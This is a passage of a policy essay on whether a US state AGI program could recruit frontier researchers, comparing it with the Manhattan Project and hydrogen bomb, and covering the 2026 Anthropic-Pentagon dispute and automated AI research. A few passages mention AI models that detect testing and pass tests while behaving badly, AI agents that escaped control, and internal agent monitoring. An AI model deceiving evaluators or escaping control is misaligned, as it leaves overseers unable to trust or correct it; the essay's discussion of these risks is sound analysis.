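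Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they cited scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that these people were a minority and that most scientists had no moral qualms about leaving decisions to others.

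Sachs (2001), who worked at Argonne, near Chicago, in 1943 and 1944, remembers it differently. In *Heisenberg's message to Bohr*, he says that most physicists there were very concerned about the moral issues and often discussed them. Both men could be right about the places they knew. Writing in CERN Courier, the physicist Nina Byers finds that many project scientists had begun to fear a postwar arms race by 1944, but that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue.

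Leaving was also harder for some than for Rotblat, a foreign civilian who could return to Liverpool. A young American who quit could lose his draft deferment, and a technician who had already been drafted could not quit. The fact that they stayed is therefore weak evidence that they still believed in the work.

The best record of late dissent comes from Chicago, where the Metallurgical Laboratory had finished most of its part and people had time to think. On 11 June 1945 seven of its scientists completed a report for the Secretary of War. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had resigned his German professorship in 1933 in protest against the Nazis. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren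 island. Five days later four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised the government that they could not propose any demonstration likely to end the war.

In July the laboratory's director polled 150 of its staff. Only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way, while 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a chance to surrender. Most of the rest preferred a demonstration without an attack, either as a warning or instead of using the weapon in the war.

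The Chicago dissenters objected to how the government would use the bomb, but they kept their jobs, and their dissent came too late to affect recruitment. Fear of Germany therefore explains why many scientists joined much better than it explains why they stayed. By 1945 they had colleagues they admired and a problem they had almost solved, and Japan was still fighting.

A state AGI program could benefit from the same inertia once it had a staff, but inertia would make it harder to recruit one. A scientist with doubts in 1945 had to take the difficult step of leaving the project, while an AI researcher with doubts about a state program only has to stay in her current job.

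### Four views of the danger from AI

Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Super Intelligence Force, thinks the main danger is that China gets there first. In remarks quoted by Townhall, he argues that coming second increases known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them. Frontier models already have military uses. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If China had the better model, its intelligence services would presumably use it against American networks. If AI systems also come to do most AI research, a small lead could become impossible to close.

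A researcher who believes this has a reason to join, as long as she expects the state program to do better than the labs. Researchers born in China, who make up a large part of the field, are a harder case. Germany had driven out many of the physicists who feared it, but most Chinese researchers in America came by choice to study or work. Many have relatives in China, and they may expect a program aimed at China to treat them as suspects.

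Other people worry more about the companies. They object that a few unelected executives are taking risks on everyone's behalf and have enormous financial reasons to keep going. According to an essay in Common Dreams, Anthropic's founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion after the first day of trading in November 2026, more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of Americans. On this view, public ownership would at least make someone answerable to voters.

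That ought to raise M for a state program, but it probably would not bring in many frontier researchers, because the people with the needed skills often own the shares. The essay also draws the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral responsibility. A researcher who accepted this might refuse to build AGI for either employer.

The argument for fearing the state itself is equally serious. Governments have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can stop a bad order if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did these jobs would remove that check. They could also watch a whole population more cheaply than any earlier secret police could. A company that misuses its models still faces courts and regulators, but a secret government program might face very little outside scrutiny.

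The Manhattan Project gives such a person more reason to worry. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of the mission that confirmed Germany had no bomb, remarked to a major on Groves's staff that the Americans would now not have to use their own. As Lamperti tells it, the major answered that if the country had such a weapon, it was going to use it. Researchers who think a government will find new uses for whatever it owns have a negative M, and secrecy lowers it further because they could not find out what those uses were. Limits that a court could enforce might reassure them more than higher pay would.

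The fourth fear is that people will lose control of the AI systems. Developers train a model rather than writing out its behavior, and they have no reliable way to check what goals it has learned. A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass every test and still behave badly in use. If AI systems took over AI research, they might produce each new generation before anyone understood the previous one.

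The nearest wartime equivalent was the idea that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and his colleagues used known physics to check this and found it extremely unlikely. Nobody can do such a calculation for AGI. A researcher who fears AGI itself would stay away from a program designed to win a race. She might join one designed to slow every lab down, since a government can restrain companies in a way no single company can. The official case for the Super Intelligence Force, however, stresses being first.

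A person can hold several of these views at once. In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts, most of whom had presented work at conferences, and it published the results in April 2025. About 55 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and about 53 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Regulating AI differs from building it, but the results do not suggest that experts who distrust companies trust the state instead.

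### What AI workers say and what they do

No published survey appears to have asked frontier-lab researchers whether they would join a state AGI program. The closest is from autumn 2019, when Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry about research funded by the Defense Department. About a quarter felt negative about doing such work, and the rest were split almost evenly between positive and neutral. Interesting problems and unusual resources attracted them. Discomfort with how the military would use the results put them off most, and they preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones.

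These figures make the recruitment problem described earlier harder. In the middle case, a citizens-only rule cut 1,000 suitable candidates to 486. If a quarter of those would not work for the military on any terms, about 365 remain, and the program would have to recruit 82 percent of them to fill 300 posts. The respondents were not frontier researchers, though, and some who felt negative might take a well-paid civilian post, while others who felt positive would never move.

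A larger survey from the same year, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, covered 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They had low trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to work on military logistics. Objections to military AI have usually been about particular uses.

Such objections led Google to give up its contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. The number later reached about 4,000, or roughly 5 percent of the staff, and about a dozen people resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it soon published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, and in February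 2025 Google dropped the rule against weapons.

For every person who resigned over Maven, more than 300 signed the letter. This gap doesn't show that the signers were insincere, since resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing. But the dozen resignations don't show how many people would refuse a new government job, because turning down a job is easier than resigning from one. The 4,000 signatures don't show this either, because someone who signs an open letter might still accept or refuse such a job. Thousands of scientists went further in the 1980s and pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defense program, but their pledge covered only grants for that program.

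In the most recent large protest by AI workers, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, an open letter that called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues described an assessment of the letter by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be.

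If pacing became necessary, they would have the government define the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies past that point would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. They are not certain that this would do more good than harm, partly because the government might regulate badly. They also want to extend the American lead over China to buy time for managing the risks, which shows that one can consistently fear both China and loss of control.

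The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted governments to do more, so they look like promising recruits for a government testing body. But the U.S.-China commission wanted a program that would race to AGI. Someone who signed because she thought development was going too fast would have a reason to refuse a job in that program, even if she trusted the government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

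In 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI lab, fought openly with the American military over who decides what AI may do. The Pentagon had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Anthropic's main model, Claude, was already running on classified networks. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

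Anthropic kept two limits on the military's use of Claude, barring fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that the company remove them and allow every lawful use, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused.

By 27 February more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to keep the same limits. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement protected the same two principles, but he later admitted it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI revised it.

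Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She said AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorization deserved more thought. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in a court filing, acting in a personal capacity.

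On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude on military work. Anthropic sued over both. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude if it dislikes the terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it may not use that law to punish the company.

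Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority decided that the government did not have to show bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating mid-operation.

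The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier with a veto would have power without a democratic mandate. But the Pentagon and Anthropic describe that veto differently. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complains that Anthropic forbids weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader set of restrictions than the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on.

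On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

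The government asked the court on 18 November to deny Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such petitions rarely succeed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most, because one judge dissented and the California court reached a conflicting result. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court intervenes, the second designation stays in force.

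The dispute suggests that many AI researchers will accept military work if it comes with limits they trust. Anthropic's staff had supported classified work for months, and Kalinowski objected to the terms of OpenAI's agreement and the haste behind it. A state program could raise M by writing such limits into law. But the Pentagon has spent most of 2026 fighting a company over two of them, and Michael also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Researchers in a state program would also have no company to negotiate limits on their behalf.

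### Would a shock bring agreement?

Supporters of a state program can reply that disagreement is normal before a crisis. Americans argued bitterly about entering the war until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The next day, Congress declared war on Japan with only one vote against. On this view, a comparable shock would settle the argument about AI, and researchers who now refuse to join would volunteer.

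Szilard had begun to worry about a German bomb by 1939 and Frisch by early 1940, because they could judge the danger from the physics. Pearl Harbor later changed what the public would accept and brought the country into agreement with them. AI researchers disagree about the threat, so a shock like Pearl Harbor would have to change the minds of experts as well as the public.

Two recent events did not unite the labs with one another or with the state. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. President Trump called it a wake-up call, yet the frontier labs stayed private and kept competing. Then war with Iran began within days of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The military went on using Claude in that war, but neither side gave up its position, and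 the appeals court later excused the government's hurried procedure because of the urgency. Iran was not a rival in AI, so the war is only a partial test of what a shared enemy would change, but it shows that a war need not end an argument about how the state uses AI.

The Cairo Review lists a geopolitical shock among the events that could push Washington toward taking control of the labs. Its examples are a Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole in control over computing power abroad, and evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its military or intelligence systems in a threatening way. These might alarm officials more than researchers. The evidence about the rival's systems would probably be secret, and people who already distrust the government may not take its word for it.

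A more persuasive event would visibly harm Americans and have a clear foreign culprit. Suppose a Chinese AI system shut down hospitals and power stations across several states, and independent experts traced the attack to China. Researchers who feared China would want to help, and many who distrusted the Pentagon might decide that a rival's AI was worse. Even then, some would follow Rabi's reasoning and stay at a private lab that was already working on defenses against such attacks. To recruit them, the government would have to show that it could use their skills better.

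An accident could have the opposite effect. If an American lab's system escaped and did the same damage, people who feared loss of control would see their warning come true. Many would refuse to help rush a more powerful system into existence, whoever owned it, but they might join a program to contain such systems or enforce a halt. Those who feared China most might instead conclude that the United States needed better systems before China exploited the damage.

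The response to smaller accidents in 2026 was already divided. Townhall welcomed the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the escaped AI agents as a way to hold people responsible, but argued that much of the talk about rogue AI was based more on science fiction than on the technology.

It may also be hard to tell an AI accident from an attack, whereas Americans quickly knew that Japan had bombed Pearl Harbor in December 1941. A foreign group could steal an American model and lose control of it, and investigators might need weeks to establish what happened. In the meantime, officials who feared China could call the incident an attack, while researchers who feared loss of control could call it an accident.

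## What the staff would have to do

Even a researcher who shared the government's view of the threat would want to know what the job was and how long it would last. The physicists who went to Los Alamos had a specific device to build and could expect to go home when the war ended. The staff of a state AGI program would pursue a goal that nobody has clearly defined, and they would start behind companies already pursuing it.

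When Martin and Halina compared AI with the bomb project in 2019, people already wanted a Manhattan Project for AI but expected less of it. Ron Brachman, who had run a program at the Pentagon's research agency, thought it would probably take one to build a system as competent as a three-year-old. The paper lists five differences:

1. Scientists had worked out the basic science before the Manhattan Project began.
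2. The technical problem was narrow and clear.
3. Refugees and wartime mobilization concentrated the world's experts on one goal.
4. No AI project had comparable funding.
5. Fear of Nazi Germany gave the work an urgency that AI lacked.

The fourth difference is out of date. Martin and Halina put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in modern money and found no AI project that cost nearly as much. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend more than twenty times that amount on AI in 2026 alone. The first two differences are about the work itself, so they affect whom a program has to hire.

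### How much physics was left to do

Martin and Halina call it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. By 1942 the project could draw on about fifty years of published research. Physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and that this released more neutrons. Frisch and Peierls had estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. This research helped recruiting, because a skeptical physicist could check on paper that the weapon would probably work.

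Plutonium makes the first difference less clear-cut. Chemists at Berkeley had discovered it only in early 1941, and by the end of 1942 they had isolated less than a milligram. Los Alamos planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In the spring and summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group tested the first samples from a reactor at Oak Ridge and found that they contained a second form of plutonium, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. In a gun, these neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle.

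Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun that July. The alternative was implosion, which uses a shell of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The explosives had to go off within about a millionth of a second of one another, or the ball would squirt out of shape. Nobody had ever done this, and in August Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory to focus on implosion.

Martin and Halina mention this problem but count it as engineering. That is mostly fair, since the theory of fission survived. But a physics measurement had ruled out the main design for half of the project, and Los Alamos suddenly needed explosives experts, electronics specialists and people who could calculate shock waves as much as it needed nuclear physicists. A program that hired only for its original plan would not have had the staff to change designs.

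### What AI researchers know

In 2019 Martin and Halina said that nobody understood the principles behind intelligence, in animals or machines. That is still broadly true, but frontier labs now have a method that works. They train a very large network to predict text, then improve it by rewarding good answers and successful actions.

The method also allows some planning. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the amount of computing used in training grows. Error was roughly proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing cut the error by about 11 percent. This lets a lab estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. Frisch and Peierls based their estimate on the properties of the uranium nucleus, whereas the AI rule only extends a line through past measurements. The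 rule doesn't predict which new abilities a lower error will bring.

According to jhallard, experiments inside the labs often succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and an ordinary-looking training run can disappoint and take careful analysis to understand. He thinks a good deal of any lab's success is luck. So the first difference has shrunk for a state that wants a better version of today's models, but it remains for one that needs an idea nobody has had yet.

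A state AGI program would need people who have already trained very large models. Los Alamos, by contrast, could take in a good physicist with no experience of bombs, because the physicist Robert Serber explained what was known in five lectures in April 1943, which filled 24 pages of notes.

### When the work would end

The Manhattan Project's second advantage was that everyone could tell when it had succeeded. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, and on 16 July 1945 its staff watched the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test. No comparable test exists for AGI. The U.S.-China commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but that definition doesn't specify which tasks a system would have to perform to qualify.

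Martin and Halina accepted that narrow AI systems could have clear goals, such as beating the best human at chess. But they thought these systems were many separate projects, with nothing to unite them into one program. That part of the argument is out of date, because a single model can now write software, translate and analyze data. A government could plausibly run one program to build such models, but it still would not know when to stop.

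Researchers keep needing new tests because AI systems solve the old ones. In one test, CORE-Bench, a model has to rerun a published study from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems managed about 20 percent of it in 2024 and had essentially solved it fifteen months later. Nobody concluded that AGI had arrived. A government could choose its own goal, such as a system that designs its successor without human help. But reaching it would probably lead to further secret work, since officials would want to use the system, protect it and stay ahead of rivals.

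This makes R, the burden of restrictions, larger than it was during the war. Recruits then could expect most of their isolation to end with the fighting. In August 1945, days after Hiroshima, the government published an official account of the project, which gave scientists a good deal they could discuss openly. A recruit to a state AGI program might have to keep its secrets for the rest of her career.

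Suppose she serves for three years, and the restrictions cost her 20 a year while she is there. If they end when she leaves, R is 20. If she must instead spend the next twenty years avoiding certain research and clearing her papers with officials, at a cost of 10 a year, the total is 60 + 200 = 260. R is then about 87, and the state would have to pay her 67 more for each year of service. If the later restrictions lapsed after two years, the total would be 80 and R about 27.

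The state might be able to afford such a limit, because secrets about AI models age quickly, as in jhallard's scenario. Training methods may stay valuable for longer, though, and security officials are seldom rewarded for releasing information early. Some recruits may also expect the job to be short. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, is less than a year away. A recruit who believed that might accept very harsh conditions for a year, if she wanted recursive self-improvement to happen.

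### Starting behind the companies

When the US government started a new industry in 1942, no domestic rival had a better reactor. DuPont and Union Carbide learned about the work from the government, which decided how much each contractor could know.

The frontier labs now hold most of the knowledge. They have the models, the code, the chips, usage records from millions of customers, and teams that have worked through several generations of models. A state could get some of these things faster than others. jhallard thinks a government could turn an existing data center over to a favored lab within weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. Any competent lab can use more chips, but improvements designed around one lab's models may not work in another's.

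Officials may not know how far behind they are. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data for about eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's research was speeding up.

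METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept secret most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked giving others a "roadmap" for going faster.

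Congress could subpoena the full report, which runs to about 100 pages. The government would then learn what Anthropic had achieved, and perhaps how, but a state program would still have to do the work itself. A delay would also put the program further behind than it once would have. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If the middle estimate holds, and a program took a year to hire its staff and get them security clearances, Anthropic would make as much progress on such tasks in that year as it used to make in two.

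### Why whole teams matter

Much of what the labs know is tacit knowledge, which people and teams carry with them but have never written down. It includes how to recognize a training run that is about to fail and which part of the code nobody should touch. jhallard points out that a government cannot seize this knowledge along with a company's files.

Building the atomic bomb also took more than a good description. Soviet scientists had Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, but they did not test a copy until August 1949. A uranium shortage also delayed them.

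Tacit knowledge is also divided among people. jhallard lists six kinds of expertise at a frontier lab, including model architecture, reinforcement learning and the numerical stability of training, and says there are more. Suppose a lab has three experts in each of the six, and each expert independently has a 50 percent chance of joining a state program. The chance of getting at least one expert in a given field is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. The chance of covering all six is 0.875⁶, or about 45 percent. A state could persuade half of a lab's experts to join and probably still lack at least one of the skills it needed.

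The program could fill the gap with someone from another lab, but the newcomer would be used to different code and habits. This helps explain why Meta's expensive recruits did not quickly return it to the leading labs. jhallard compares a good research group to a professional sports team, where how the players work together matters as much as their talent.

In practice, researchers' decisions to join aren't independent, because they follow colleagues they respect, and this could help a state. Robert Wilson's team at Princeton, which included Richard Feynman, had been working on a method of separating uranium. When the government dropped the method, Los Alamos benefited because most of the team moved there together in 1943, already used to working with one another. An AI lab is unlikely to release its core team in the same way, because it still has work for them.

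Nobody seems to have published a careful count of how many people know how to train a frontier model. The 200 irreplaceable people in jhallard's example were only an illustration. If four labs each had 200, there would be 800 such people in the world. If about 49 percent of them were American citizens, as estimated earlier for suitable candidates, that would be roughly 390 people. A citizens-only program that needed 300 would have to recruit more than three quarters of them, which would leave the private labs with few citizens who could do the work.

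### AI that does AI research

A state might avoid this problem if AI systems could replace most of the researchers. In a scenario from Anthropic's June 2026 essay, as described by The Decoder, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its own research AI was doing. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization, on which 0 means work done without AI and 5 means work done without people. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above,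 and none was at level 5.

Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude sorted the tasks and investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A list like this could miss new kinds of work that people took up as AI took over their old work, but TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a comparison with tasks from January found no increase in entirely new human work. Claude could still misjudge AI's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that other labs have no standard method for producing comparable figures.

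OpenAI also announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Neither claim shows that AI can decide what to research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. For each paper, they gave an AI agent (a model that can use a computer and run experiments by itself) the central question, six days, $3,000 of model access and a supply of specialized chips. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for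 the conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, though nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped the best ones after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results instead. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the flawed design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

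Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but the labs have since built stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also admit they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions like these. If most progress comes from improving scores that a computer can check, agents with poor research judgment could still do much of the work.

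METR's findings fit this picture of strong but dependent assistants. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, used chiefly to help people rather than to work alone. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, though these figures come from informal polls and interviews. The company's pace only doubled, which suggests that much of the process hasn't sped up.

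Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives a rough idea of how much. If AI makes a fraction f of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

For this to equal 2, f has to be 6/11, or about 55 percent. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, the other 45 percent would limit the overall pace to 2.2 times the original. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that one slow step, human review of AI-written code, has already become a constraint at the company.

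The 45 percent will shrink if AI learns to do those steps too. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously limit progress over the next year, but it wasn't confident in this. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that public evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

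### Fewer people, or a few who matter more

For a state, the hopeful reading is that it could wait and hire a much smaller team. Earlier examples assumed 486 eligible citizens and 300 posts, and a payroll of $2.5 billion. With the same pool and payroll, automation would change the numbers as follows:

| Posts to fill | Share of the 486 who must accept | Money available per person |
|---:|---:|---:|
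| 300 | 62% | $8.3 million |
| 100 | 21% | $25 million |
| 50 | 10% | $50 million |

At 50 posts, the program could refuse anyone it doubted and match all but the highest private offers.

But the pool may shrink along with the number of posts. Directing thousands of agents takes judgment that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked, such as knowing when to abandon an approach and what result would settle a question. If only 80 of the 486 were good enough at this, filling 50 posts would again require 63 percent of them to accept. Those 80 would also be worth more to their employers, who would pay more to keep them. A larger A could therefore cancel much of what the state saved by hiring fewer people.

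A small team would also make each bad hire more dangerous. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and the monitoring system sent roughly 50 cases a week to people for review. A spy among the few people who direct such agents could learn more than Fuchs did, and perhaps alter the work without colleagues noticing. The state would want to vet and watch these people more closely, which would raise R for the candidates with the best alternatives.

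The program would also need AI systems as good as its competitors'. A researcher who says that an internal model makes her 12 times as productive will be reluctant to move somewhere that doesn't have it, even for more money. Companies decide who can use their models, and they can withdraw access later. jhallard cites reports that staff at Elon Musk's xAI wrote software with Claude until Anthropic cut them off. A state could negotiate for access, or compel a lab to provide it, before hiring anyone. For now, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk could keep contractors on a military-run AGI program from using Claude.

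## Three later programs that lacked some wartime conditions

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the main reasons for staying at Los Alamos weakened together. The war was over, fewer men needed a deferment, and universities were offering large salaries to rebuild their staffs. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the laboratory's staff fell from a wartime peak of 3,000 to close to 1,000 by October. The Manhattan District recorded that all eight wartime leaders of its technical divisions had left by 8 February 1946. Because the changes happened together, these departures can't show which one mattered most. Three later American programs, each lacking some of the wartime conditions, provide slightly better evidence.

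### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off fusion in forms of hydrogen and might be a thousand times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, led by Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort. But on 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would try to build the weapon.

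*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the recruiting campaign that followed. In March, Teller published an appeal titled "Back to the Laboratories". He complained that physicists had been on "a honeymoon with mesons", the particles many of them were studying, and told them the holiday was over. But several of the theorists he most wanted stayed away. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, reported that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Julian Schwinger of Harvard was also unwilling, though Bradbury thought he might come if the university's president encouraged him.

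Some scientists refused on moral grounds. Hans Bethe, who had run theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, told Bradbury in February that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". Fermi had turned Teller down before Truman's decision. In an interview published by Web of Stories, Teller recalled Fermi saying that he would not work on the bomb and hoped it would fail.

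Bradbury attributed much of the trouble to the example set by Oppenheimer, Bethe and others. He told an official at the Commission that they lacked enthusiasm and that this affected the people they influenced. If he was right, their reluctance lowered M, the value of the mission and colleagues, for other candidates. Oppenheimer did not campaign against the project that spring, but Bradbury thought even his neutrality was doing harm.

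Klaus Fuchs's espionage, which became public three days after Truman's announcement, did not change the refusers' minds. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission, planned to show Bethe parts of Fuchs's confession, expecting it to persuade him and, with him, other physicists. According to Galison and Bernstein, the case did not change Bethe's position.

Bethe had told Bradbury that his answer might change if war broke out. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, Bethe agreed that summer to work on the project as a consultant, but he did not yet share its aim. At Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing in 1954, he testified that his main motive had been to prove the bomb impossible (Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). A proof would have applied to the Soviet Union too, and he thought it would make both countries safer.

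He lost that hope in the spring of 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work. Bethe now thought the United States should have the weapon first. According to *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), he spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953, but in 1954 he still called the development of the hydrogen bomb a calamity.

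The military draft can't explain Bethe's decision, because he was 43 when he refused and 44 when he agreed. His M changed twice. In the summer of 1950, joining gave him a chance to show that the project was futile, and a year later, to keep the Soviet Union from getting ahead. A researcher who fears loss of control might likewise join a state AGI program to find out whether the danger is real, but the program shouldn't count on her if she concludes that it is.

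The Korean War made the Soviet threat look more urgent to younger physicists, and it also revived the draft. The government had drafted nobody since early 1949, but within months of the invasion it was again calling up men aged 19 to 25. By January 1951 the physicist John Wheeler assumed that graduate students would have to get part of their training on university war projects. If a 24-year-old theorist joined one that winter, nobody can tell whether he did so because of the Soviet threat or to avoid the draft.

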